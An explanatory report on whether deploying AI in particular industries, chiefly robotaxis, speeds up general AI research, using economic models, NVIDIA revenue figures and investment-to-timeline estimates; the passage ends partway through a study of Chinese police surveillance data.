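# Whether using AI in particular industries speeds up general AI progress

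## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Companies use artificial intelligence in particular industries, for example to drive taxis, read medical scans, forecast the weather and write software. Other teams, sometimes at the same company, build general AI systems that can handle many kinds of task. The industrial work may help the general research by paying for chips, producing data, training engineers or developing methods that also work in general systems. People disagree about how much it helps, and two practical decisions depend on the answer.

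One version of the question is whether banning robotaxis would slow general AI. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, according to BGR's *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*. New York has kept the company out mainly to protect drivers' jobs. San Diego's council wanted tighter rules because robotaxis blocked emergency crews and threatened livelihoods, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). Neither dispute was about general AI, but people might still welcome or fear such a ban depending on whether they want general AI to arrive later or sooner. Both reactions assume that driving research contributes to general AI research.

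The other decision is whether governments that halted general AI development could safely let robotaxis continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop large training runs but leaves room to exempt named narrow uses, which could include self-driving vehicles. Such an exemption is safe only if work on self-driving does not advance general AI during the halt.

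### Terms

Sector-specific deployment means using AI in one industry or for one purpose, such as Waymo's taxis. General capability is the ability of one AI system to do many kinds of task, including tasks it wasn't built for. A chatbot that can summarise a report, find a bug in a program and translate a letter has a good deal of general capability. A specialised system, such as a chess program, is an AI system built or trained for one domain and of little use outside it. A general-purpose model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, is a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

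Deployment in one sector does not require a specialised system. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters is deploying AI in a sector-specific way, although only the task is specialised.

The distinction between specialised and general models matters legally in Europe because the AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both criteria is still excluded if it can do only a narrow range of tasks well. The Commission's examples of excluded models include ones trained with ten times that much computation solely to play chess, model the weather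 or transcribe speech, provided they do nothing else well.

Some systems are hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules, and biologists can adapt models of this type to several jobs, such as finding where a drug might bind to a protein. It generates no language, so it would normally fail the Commission's rule of thumb. Since it is of little use outside biology, "specialised system" is the better label. Self-driving cars are easier to classify, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets them aside as narrow systems. A car steered by an adapted general-purpose model would be harder to call narrow.

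### Training, fine-tuning and computing power

Specialised and general systems mostly learn in the same way, which is one reason to expect some advances in one to carry over to the other. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, known as weights. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers of general-purpose models begin by training them on a very broad collection of text, images and sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

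Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, usually specialised, set of data. The same report gives the example of a general-purpose model that is fine-tuned on a large collection of radiological images. The medical product is built from the general model, so general research helps the sector. Whether work in the sector also helps general research is a separate question.

Computing power, or compute, covers chips and the software and infrastructure that run them. A training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. This total is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training examples, so doubling both takes about four times the compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, 10²³ FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and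 a large dataset. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from early 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Because of these costs, money and chips come first in the list of ways an industry might matter.

### The feedback channels

A feedback channel is a route by which deployment in a sector adds to general AI research. There are four:

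- Money and chips: a sector's revenue and investors can pay for general research, and its orders can encourage manufacturers to make more or better chips.
- Data and trained models: recordings from a deployed system, or a model trained on them, can go into building a general-purpose model.
- Methods and people: engineers can work out a technique or learn a skill in one industry and take it to a laboratory that builds general systems.
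- Tools that speed up research itself: some products, such as programs that write software, are things that AI researchers use in their own work.

### The counterfactual test

A sector's contribution to general AI research counts only if the research would otherwise have lacked it or had it later. Money, data or people moving along one of these routes does not by itself show that general AI advanced faster. If engineers at a robotaxi company publish a better way to train networks on video in March, and a language-model laboratory would otherwise have found the same method in September, general research gets the method six months early. If the laboratory would have found it in March anyway, the company has not sped up general research, however many later papers cite its work. The gain is *t*₀ − *t*₁, where *t*₀ is the date general researchers would have had the method without the sector and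 *t*₁ is the date they actually had it.

The engineers who spent those years on cars might otherwise have worked on general models, and the investors' money and the chips might also have gone there. The counterfactual effect of the whole sector is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. That effect equals the gains minus the progress lost because the sector drew those resources away, so it can be negative.

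Nobody observes the world without robotaxis, so judgements about *t*₀ rest partly on opinion. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects informed opinion on a related question. The organisation, which gives career advice, asked 22 people whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities, and 11 replied. One respondent gave less weight to work that closely resembles what others are doing anyway. The same person thought that applying machine learning to a real-world problem probably matters much more for that problem than for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people), and worried far more about work that makes training large models more efficient. Another expected the incentives for capabilities work to far outweigh any boost from the people 80,000 Hours advises.

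Both replies suggest that a typical sector project has a small counterfactual effect. But they concern one person's choice of job, and adding or removing an industry that has attracted billions of dollars would be a much larger change. The reply about efficiency is more useful for judging an industry because it focuses on what the engineers are working on. The same company may have one team teaching a system to recognise traffic cones and another finding a cheaper way to train any large network.

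The right comparison also depends on the decision being made. If a city bans robotaxis, the company can still drive elsewhere and general AI laboratories keep working at full strength, so they may well discover on their own most of what they would have learned from cars. Under a halt on general AI, those laboratories would stop their large training runs, and an exempted driving company could be one of the few places still doing such runs or trying new methods. Driving research might therefore contribute too little to general AI to matter for the ban, but enough to matter for the exemption.

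### Three claims that people merge

Public discussion of AI and driving often mixes three different claims. The least controversial is that AI helps the sector. An article from NYU Stern, New York University's business school, proposed that self-driving vehicles might be AI's "killer app", the product that finally brings growth on the scale of steam or electricity. AI would interpret the data from each car's cameras and sensors, and the benefits would go to transport and the economy.

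The next claim is that work in the sector improves AI for that sector. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra restates Narayanan's view that developers have to try self-driving cars in real conditions because the cars must encounter failures to learn from them. This is a good reason to think that deploying more robotaxis improves them, but it doesn't establish whether learning to handle an unusual junction makes a system any better at an unrelated task such as chemistry.

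The question concerns only the remaining claim, that work in the sector improves general AI. People often make this claim in words that would fit the other claims equally well. Government Technology's *Autonomous Vehicles to Have Huge Impact on Economy, Tech Sector* quotes US senator Gary Peters, a leading supporter of a bill on self-driving cars, calling them "the moonshot" for artificial intelligence and machine learning. Peters may have meant that driving is an unusually ambitious use of AI, or that the effort would advance the whole field.

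The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues in more detail that AI surpassing people across all domains is likely to depend on slow and expensive deployment in the real world. It reasons that nothing gets good at most tasks without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for such practice. If that is right, deployment across the whole economy matters a great deal to general progress, but deployment in any single industry would contribute little. A system that must practise each skill to acquire it would learn little besides driving from millions of miles on the road, and would still need practice in law, surgery and plumbing.

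### An early statement of the claim

In 2019 Axios published *The spillover benefits of AV technology could be wide-ranging* by Rob Toews, an investor at Highland Capital who had earlier worked on strategy at Zoox, a robotaxi developer. Toews wrote that competition among makers of mobile devices had produced better and cheaper cameras, batteries and wireless chips, which then changed satellites and drones. He expected the billions going into autonomous vehicles (AVs) to have a similar effect through laser sensors, simulation software, detailed 3D maps and "core machine learning capabilities". He wrote that driving research was already advancing machine learning for object recognition, prediction and path planning, with uses across industries.

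Sensors and maps can be valuable to a warehouse or an advertiser without making any AI system more general. Simulation is more relevant, since Toews argued that artificial data from virtual worlds would let companies train networks without first collecting huge private datasets. Only his passage on machine learning bears directly on the question, and it depends on an ambiguity in the word "general". In his examples, crop monitoring and automated diagnosis from medical images, a technique moves from one specialised system to another. That would make the technique widely useful, which is different from making one system able to do many kinds of task.

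The article also includes no measured case. It doesn't give a date for any method, name a laboratory that adopted one, or estimate the time saved. Toews worked in venture investment and had worked in the industry he was describing, and he expected most of the benefits to come over the long term. His article is best read as a clear hypothesis. Nothing in it rules the hypothesis out, and the mobile-phone analogy gives some reason to take it seriously for hardware.

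### What would support or undermine it

Each channel calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Channel | Would support the claim | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Money and chips | General laboratories obtain funds or chips that they would not have had without the sector's revenue or orders | The sector buys a small share of AI chips, or competes with general laboratories for the same chips and investors |
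| Data and trained models | A general-purpose model improves at unrelated tasks after training on the sector's data | The model gains nothing outside the sector, or gets worse there |
| Methods and people | General laboratories adopt a technique that the sector had first and that nobody else was close to finding | The sector mainly borrows its techniques and models from general research |
| Research tools | AI researchers complete more or better work with the sector's product | AI researchers have no use for the product, or the time it saves them disappears into other delays |

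The data channel is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers can train two copies of a model, give one of them driving data and the other an equal quantity of ordinary data, and compare the two on tasks unrelated to driving. Any difference is transfer, a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another, and it can be positive or negative. If the quantities weren't equal, an improvement might come only from longer training.

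Methods are harder to assess, because publishing an idea first does not show that a team sped up general progress. A driving team may publish first while three other groups are writing up the same idea. Historians of a technique can look for near-simultaneous discoveries and ask the people who adopted it where they learned it. Staff records are similarly hard to interpret. An engineer who leaves a car company for a language-model laboratory brings real skills, but the laboratory might otherwise have hired someone equally good, or hired the same engineer two years earlier.

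Robotaxis and chatbots both improved greatly in the years after Toews wrote, but this is very weak evidence that one helped the other, because both would have improved if they had only drawn on the same better chips and published research. Evidence of which field borrowed from the other is more useful. If car companies adopted techniques and models after general AI laboratories had developed them, and seldom the reverse, then the driving industry was largely a customer of general AI, and its absence would slow general research only to the extent that its money had been funding that research.

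## How demand from one industry becomes money and chips for general research

Self-driving companies and general AI laboratories buy chips from the same manufacturer and seek funding in the same capital markets. The self-driving companies' orders and successes can therefore help the laboratories, or take chips and investment away from them. Alphabet could also put any profits from Waymo into developing Gemini.

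### A technology with many buyers

Economists have a standard model of how one industry's purchases help another. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, describe a technology that many industries use and that keeps improving. As it improves, innovation in those industries becomes more rewarding, and their innovation in turn makes it more rewarding to improve the technology. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. (They abbreviate the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with OpenAI's models of that name.)

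The electric motor shows how a general technology and the industries that use it help each other advance. A factory with a steam engine had to group its machines around the belts and shafts that carried the power. Small electric motors let the owner put each machine wherever the work flowed best. As motors became cheaper and better, redesigning a factory became worthwhile, and owners who did so bought more motors. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1900 and over 80% by 1930.

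In AI, the shared technology is the AI chip. Self-driving-car companies and general AI laboratories both buy these chips, and one group's purchases can benefit the other even if the two never deal with each other.

The model has three main quantities. The chip maker sells at a price *w* and chooses the quality *z* of its chips. Each industry *a* chooses *T*ₐ, the level of its own technology, such as how well its driving software works. The industry picks *T*ₐ to make this payoff as large as possible:

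πᵃ(*w*, *z*, *T*ₐ) − *C*ᵃ(*T*ₐ)

πᵃ is what the industry earns before paying for research and development (R&D), and *C*ᵃ is the cost of the R&D. The crucial assumption is that better chips raise the return on the industry's own R&D (∂²πᵃ/∂*z*∂*T*ₐ ≥ 0). The industry keeps investing until another dollar of R&D would bring in only a dollar. This gives its reaction function, *T*ₐ = *R*ᵃ(*z*, *w*), which is the best level of *T*ₐ for any chip quality *z* and price *w*, and which rises with *z*.

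The chip maker's payoff adds up its sales to all industries. If each chip costs *c* to make and industry *a* buys *X*ᵃ of them, the chip maker chooses *z* to maximise:

(*w* − *c*) Σ *X*ᵃ(*w*, *z*, *T*ₐ) − *C*ᵍ(*z*)

The last term is the cost of the chip maker's own R&D. The chip maker's reaction function is *z* = *R*ᵍ(*T*, *c*), where *T* stands for the technology levels of all the industries together. This function also slopes upwards, because an industry with better products demands more from its chips, which makes improving them profitable. The market is in equilibrium when every industry and the chip maker are on their reaction functions.

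When a self-driving company decides how much to invest, it ignores the benefit that laboratories will get from better chips, and the laboratories likewise ignore the benefit to self-driving. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that ordinary market dealings therefore produce "too little, too late" innovation on both sides. This supports the idea that sectors help one another through a shared supplier, but it doesn't show how much they help. The paper contains no numerical example, so a small invented one is useful.

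### A worked case with two buyers

Suppose that laboratories and driving companies are the only buyers. Let *s*ₐ be the size of each group, with the two sizes adding up to 1, and let its demand for chips be *s*ₐ(*z* + *T*ₐ + *zT*ₐ). The product *zT*ₐ makes chip quality and the buyer's own technology reinforce each other. Suppose also that each unit of demand earns one unit of money for the buyer and one for the chip maker. If R&D costs the buyer *s*ₐ*T*ₐ² and the chip maker *z*², the payoffs are:

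- for each group of buyers, *s*ₐ(*z* + *T*ₐ + *zT*ₐ) − *s*ₐ*T*ₐ²
- for the chip maker, Σ *s*ₐ(*z* + *T*ₐ + *zT*ₐ) − *z*²

Maximising them gives the reaction functions *T*ₐ = (1 + *z*)/2 and *z* = ½ Σ *s*ₐ(1 + *T*ₐ). With both groups in the market, *z* = 1 and *T*ₐ = 1 satisfy both equations.

Suppose the driving companies made up half the market and then disappeared. The chip maker cuts quality from 1 to 0.5. Laboratories get less from their own R&D when chips are worse, so they do less of it, and their technology level falls to 0.75. This lowers their demand for chips, and the chip maker cuts quality again, to 0.44. The adjustments shrink each round until chip quality, *z*, settles at 0.43 and the laboratories' technology at 0.71. In general, if driving's share of the market was *s*, chip quality settles at 3(1 − *s*)/(3 + *s*).

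| Driving's position before it disappears | Chip quality afterwards | Laboratories' technology afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Half of chip demand | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| A tenth of chip demand | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| A hundredth of chip demand | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| Any size, but with separate chips of its own | 1 | 1 |

Losing a buyer with 1% of demand lowers chip quality by about 1.3%. The first cut accounts for 1 percentage point, and feedback adds a third of a point. The feedback would be stronger if each side reacted more sharply to the other. It multiplies a small initial loss by 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the product of the two slopes. Here *p* is ¼, so the multiplier is 1.33. If *p* were 0.9, the multiplier would be 10, and losing the same buyer would lower quality by about 10%. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed a way to estimate the strength of the feedback from R&D figures but didn't carry it out.

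The bottom row of the table covers an industry that develops a separate technology. A driving industry with its own chips does not help the laboratories' supplier, however large it grows. The separation may be only partial. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat quality, *z*, as a single number for convenience, but note that it has many dimensions. A carmaker may want a chip that uses little power and withstands the heat of a parked car, while a laboratory may want thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so the carmaker's money pays for improvements that the laboratory hardly needs.

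The model also assumes that the chip maker can produce any number of chips at the same cost per chip, which doesn't fit the current market. In November 2026 Colette Kress, interim chief executive of the chip designer NVIDIA, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. During a shortage, a driving company that buys chips for its data centre may slow general research by making a laboratory wait for chips. Over several years, the company's orders could still speed up that research by encouraging suppliers to build more factories.

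### Early buyers and gaming cards

Some buyers have mattered more than their share of sales would suggest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg discuss the US Defense Department, which in the 1950s and 1960s was willing to pay a great deal for microelectronic components that nobody could yet make. It also took on part of the risk by guaranteeing purchases. Two private buyers, the Bell telephone system and IBM, also contributed directly to fundamental advances.

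Transport played a similar role in the nineteenth century. Railways needed steel rails, and both railways and steamships needed metal that could hold steam under pressure, so they paid for better materials that other industries then used. Robotaxis might do the same for AI, but according to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, the progress such a buyer pays for must be generally useful. They also expect the mutual benefit between a technology and its users to weaken as the technology matures.

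A buyer can supply information as well as money. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, buyer and supplier take turns, each developing its next generation of technology after seeing the other's latest. Both end up with better technology if they can forecast each other's plans. Their example is Intel, which made circuit boards for personal computers at no profit, partly to learn what its next microprocessor should include. A carmaker that works closely with a chip designer might influence the next chip in the same way. But laboratories that place far larger orders can also influence it, and their requirements are the ones that matter for general research.

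Video games are the best example of a consumer market that supplied hardware for general AI. NVIDIA originally designed its graphics processing units (GPUs) for gaming, and developers now use them widely to train and run AI models, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment*. A graphics card calculates the colours of many points on a screen at the same time. Training a neural network also involves huge numbers of simple calculations that can run in parallel, so gaming chips suited AI researchers with little change.

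Gaming met every condition for a large effect. Players were a large part of the market, and they bought the same chips that researchers later needed, before AI laboratories had much money to buy their own. Without games, some other industry might have bought parallel processors in similar numbers, so nobody can say how many years gaming sped up general AI progress. It is still hard to believe that the laboratories could have financed the same chips as early.

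NVIDIA now promotes its gaming cards partly on AI features that improve the picture, so players benefit from AI research. Gaming sales reached a record $16.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, but they made up only about 7% of the company's revenue. Losing those sales would therefore hurt general AI far less than it would have fifteen years ago.

### NVIDIA's sales by market

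NVIDIA's automotive sales are much smaller than its gaming sales. NVIDIA (2026) reported the figures below for fiscal year 2026, which ended on January 25, 2026. The shares of revenue are calculated from its total of $215.9 billion.

| Market | Revenue | Share of total | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $193.7 billion | 89.7% | 68% |
| Gaming | $16.0 billion | 7.4% | 41% |
| Professional graphics | $3.2 billion | 1.5% | 70% |
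| Automotive | $2.3 billion | 1.1% | 39% |

Automotive revenue was a record, but it grew much more slowly than data-centre revenue. In the last quarter of that year, automotive revenue was up 6% from a year earlier, while data-centre revenue was up 75%. Over the full year, data-centre revenue grew by about $78 billion, more than thirty times total automotive revenue.

NVIDIA spent $18.5 billion on R&D in the same year. If each market paid for this in proportion to its share of NVIDIA's revenue, car companies contributed about $200 million. Losing that money would hardly have changed the company's plans for data-centre chips. In the worked case above, chip quality would fall by about 1.4% if a buyer with 1.1% of demand left.

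These are the last separate figures for cars. Since its results for the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA has divided its sales only into data centres and "edge computing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports gaming GPU sales as a separate segment*. Edge computing combines cars with personal computers, workstations, robots, game consoles and telecoms equipment. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion, and Tom's Hardware put edge computing at $8.2 billion. At that rate, two days of data-centre sales bring in as much as car companies spent in all of fiscal 2026.

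NVIDIA's automotive figure is an imperfect measure of the driving industry. It overstates what robotaxi companies buy because it includes hardware for driver assistance in ordinary cars, such as a new Mercedes-Benz model. It leaves out the data-centre chips that driving companies use to train their software, which NVIDIA would count as data-centre sales, and the AI chips that some large technology companies design for their own use. Chips of this last kind belong on both sides of the comparison, since a company such as Alphabet can use them for cars or for general models.

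### From extra money to an earlier date

Estimating how much sooner general AI will arrive because of an industry's share of chip sales requires converting money into time. The most explicit attempt at this conversion came out of an argument in early 2023. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the kind they prefer. He argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF had not sped up AI much. Oliver Habryka, who had spent two years arguing that the method removed an obstacle to selling AI products, disagreed and pointed to ChatGPT.

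Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, mainly by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano first called this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because the public hadn't realised how good language models had become, and that people would have found out anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 appeared. He suggested asking instead how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

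The two came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including both start-ups and large companies. Christiano said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2 to 5%, to a total of that size. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money lasted only a year. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

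Habryka's own estimate was about eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT was three to five times as effective as typical AI investment because more of it went directly towards AGI, and he saw some chance that the race had made a very large difference. He also supposed that a dollar spent on applications of AI, which would include robotaxis, brings AGI closer by about a tenth as much as a dollar of direct AGI research. He called that number a random guess with huge uncertainty.

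These numbers are all guesses from an argument about a chatbot, and neither man measured anything or built a model. They still allow a rough calculation that shows which assumptions most affect the result. Dividing one week by 2% gives 3.5 days for each 1% of extra investment, and dividing two weeks by 5% gives 2.8, so the working figure is about 3 days if the extra investment continues. Pairing one week with 5% and two weeks with 2% widens the range to between 1.4 and 7 days. Habryka's estimate works out to about 25 days for each 1%, although it includes his allowance for the race.

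A later model provides a check. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied a measure of progress from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues connected it to computing power with two equations:

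*Y* = *F*(*AC*)  and  d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, so *AC* is the effective amount of training. In the other equation, algorithmic progress depends on *E*, the compute that researchers use for experiments, and β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow together at a steady rate, *A* settles into steady growth as well. Since the time horizon has also grown steadily, its growth rate must then be proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

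The value of 1% more compute follows from this result. A laboratory that permanently has 1% more compute than planned is ahead of its old path by the time compute normally takes to grow by 1%, however strong the link between compute and the time horizon is. At OpenAI, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, both doubling about every seven months. At that pace, compute grows by 1% in roughly 3 days, which is almost exactly the lead that Christiano's guess implies.

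The agreement is partly luck, because Christiano was thinking about money and the arrival of AGI, whereas the model deals with compute and software tasks. One per cent more money buys one per cent more compute only if suppliers can deliver it at the same price. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without extra chips. If that happened, an early contribution might be worth more than it is in the model.

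Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. If the theory is right, each tenfold increase in compute should multiply the time horizon by a constant factor at any scale. A single slope fitted across 30 results explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers don't regard the test as decisive.

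The 3-day figure also depends on how fast compute is growing. If compute doubled every year, an extra 1% would be worth about 5 days, and if it doubled every two years, about 10. This could soon matter because OpenAI projected that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, the model's forecast for when AI can complete month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. A large, lasting change in spending can therefore shift such dates by years, even though a 1% change shifts them by days.

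### The robotaxi calculation

The conversion gives a simple formula. The number of days gained is:

*k* × 100 × *d* × *I*/*G*

*I* is spending on driving and *G* is spending on general AI. The discount *d* is the value of a dollar spent on driving compared with a dollar spent directly on general research, and *k* is the number of days gained for each 1% of extra investment. *I* and *G* have to measure the same thing over the same period. For example, comparing the money robotaxi companies have raised over ten years with one year of spending by laboratories would greatly overstate driving's importance.

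NVIDIA's sales meet that requirement because both amounts are one company's revenue in the same year. Automotive sales of $2.3 billion were 1.2% of data-centre sales of $193.7 billion. Habryka's tenfold discount reduces this to 0.12%. If each 1% brings general AI forward by 3 days, the driving industry brings it forward by about 9 hours. The following table changes one assumption at a time, except in the bottom row.

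| Assumption | Time gained |
|---|---|
| Starting case: 1.2% of data-centre sales, tenfold discount, 3 days for each 1% | 9 hours |
| 1.4 days for each 1% | 4 hours |
| 7 days for each 1% | 20 hours |
| 25 days for each 1%, from Habryka's estimate | 3 days |
| A driving dollar is worth a hundredth of a research dollar | 50 minutes |
| A driving dollar is worth as much as a research dollar | 3.6 days |
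| Only half of data-centre sales serve general AI | 17 hours |
| Driving companies also account for $10 billion of the data-centre sales | 2 days |
| Driving spending is 3% of general spending, as with $15 billion against $500 billion | 22 hours |
| All edge computing in the October 2026 quarter counts as driving | 2.3 days |
| All edge computing counts as driving, no discount, 7 days for each 1% | 53 days |

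Most of the results are between an hour and four days. The result in the bottom row is almost eight weeks, but only if every gaming card and workstation chip is counted as part of a robotaxi and each dollar helps general AI as much as a dollar of direct research. The $10 billion of data-centre purchases and the comparison of $15 billion with $500 billion are invented to show how the result changes with different amounts. A ban in one city would have a smaller effect than any of these cases, because it would remove only part of the industry's spending.

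The discount is the most doubtful figure, because Habryka had no data for it and applications differ greatly. For example, money for cleaning sensors or leasing depots does nothing for general AI, but money for training a large network on video might help quite a lot if the methods or the model are useful elsewhere.

The table also leaves out what investors would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose that a fraction *q* of driving investment would have gone directly into general research if robotaxis didn't exist. The net value of a driving dollar is then *d* − *q*. With a tenfold discount, driving investment slows general AI if *q* is above 10%. If *q* were 20%, the starting case would change from a gain of 9 hours to a loss of 9 hours. Investors who like AI could easily have put that share into general research instead, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

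*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply by the AI safety company Conjecture to Christiano's defence of RLHF, argues against dismissing small effects. It says AI progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small speedup now can bring a dangerous system significantly closer. But if progress follows a fixed exponential path, a speedup of 3 days today brings every later milestone forward by only 3 days, even though the difference in capability grows over time. To save months, a small speedup has to increase the rate of growth, for instance by drawing in investors who then attract others.

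Conjecture also warned that contributions add up if everyone excuses their own as negligible, which is a fair criticism of judging industries one by one. Ten industries like the one in the starting case would together bring general AI forward by about three and a half days. A government would need to restrict a great many applications to delay general AI by much.

### Visible successes and investors' expectations

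If the success of robotaxis brings money to AI in general, that could matter far more than what robotaxi companies spend. Passengers can see that the technology works, and an investor who rides in a driverless car may decide to back other AI companies. ChatGPT is a precedent. Habryka based his high estimate of its effect on the competition it started and the companies it brought into the field, neither of which appears in ChatGPT's own sales.

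If each dollar invested in driving leads others to put *m* extra dollars into general research, the value of a driving dollar in the formula rises from *d* to *d* + *m*. If *m* is 1, the speedup in the starting case grows from 9 hours to about 4 days. For driving to bring general AI forward by a month, each driving dollar would have to attract a little over $8 of extra general research money.

The success of robotaxis seems unlikely to draw much investment into general AI research. Companies that rushed to compete with ChatGPT had to build general-purpose models, because that was the product, whereas a company that wants to compete with Waymo needs cars, sensors, permits and driving software. Some investors may draw a wider lesson about AI from driverless taxis, but it would have been more of a revelation before the public had chatbots. In 2026, investors can judge general models by using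 them.

It is also easy to overestimate how much one event changed AI investment. Christiano objected that if people assigned billions of dollars to every important product, company and decision in AI, the total would exceed all the variation in investment. He later agreed that this was too strict, because independent causes partly cancel out. A hundred independent causes that typically shift investment by $10 billion each, some up and some down, would together produce a typical swing of only $100 billion. Several products can therefore each have a large effect, but a claim about any one of them still needs its own evidence. For robotaxis, that evidence would have to show that particular investors put money into general AI because of robotaxis.

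Much depends on what investors expect. In the autumn of 2026, shares in AI companies fell even though the business was growing quickly. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*, NVIDIA's revenue in the quarter to October was twice that of a year earlier, yet investors were asking whether such huge spending on AI and data centres could last. This suggests that their doubts were about future returns.

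Much of the spending is committed years ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that by the end of October, NVIDIA had promised its suppliers $390 billion, including $203 billion for its fiscal year 2028. NVIDIA was also backing up to $105 billion of credit for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Lenders and suppliers enter such agreements because they expect general AI to earn money for a long time. If they stopped expecting this, general research could lose much more than the car industry spends on chips.

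So far the fall in share prices hasn't had that effect on orders. NVIDIA raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to 75%, and its commitments to suppliers grew by $111 billion in three months. Spending may still fall later, because data-centre projects take years while share prices can change in a day. The episode is good evidence that investors' confidence can change quickly, but weaker evidence that such a change quickly affects how much research is done.

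Robotaxis could help maintain confidence in AI during a period of doubt, and a serious accident or the failure of a robotaxi company could damage it. But a lender deciding whether to finance a data centre for language models will mostly want to know whether language models make money. Subscriptions to coding tools, which customers often pay directly to the laboratories, are much better evidence of that than taxi fares.

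## Whether data and training from one sector improve models elsewhere

Money from a robotaxi company can buy the same chips as any other money, but the company's driving recordings help general AI only if a model can learn something from them besides driving. A sector's data can be useful elsewhere in two ways. A company can reuse its recordings, or a model it has trained on them, in products for other customers. Or a developer can train a general-purpose model on the sector's tasks, which changes the model's weights and so may change how well it does other tasks.

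### Police video and shop software

The best evidence on reuse comes from Chinese companies that sell facial-recognition software to the police. A police contract gives a company access to surveillance video that it could not get privately. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Companies can use such video, or an algorithm trained on it, to make commercial products like software that tracks shoppers through a store.

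Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured whether police data led to more commercial software. They start from a simple model. For a given company and type of contract, the output of commercial software, *Q*, and of government software, *Q*′, depends on four inputs:

*Q* = *F*(*d*, *p*, *s*, *n*)  and  *Q*′ = *G*(*d*, *p*, *s*, *n*′)

Here *d* is government data, *p* is private data and *s* covers other inputs that both kinds of work can share, such as tools for managing large datasets. The same *d* appears in both equations because using a video for a police product doesn't use it up. Engineers' time belongs in *n* or *n*′ because an engineer working on a police system can't also work on one for shops. A contract can therefore raise or lower a company's commercial output, depending on whether the benefit of the shared data outweighs the lost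 engineering time.

To find out which happens, the three economists identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies, matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and counted the software they registered with the government. A police contract brings money, reputation and contacts as well as data, so the economists compared police contracts that came with much more video to those that came with less. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer.

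Economists call this a triple-differences design. It compares companies before and after their first contract, companies that have a contract with those still waiting for one, and data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. In compact form, the equation is:

*y*ᵢₜ = β₁ₖ*D*ᵢ + β₂ₖ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

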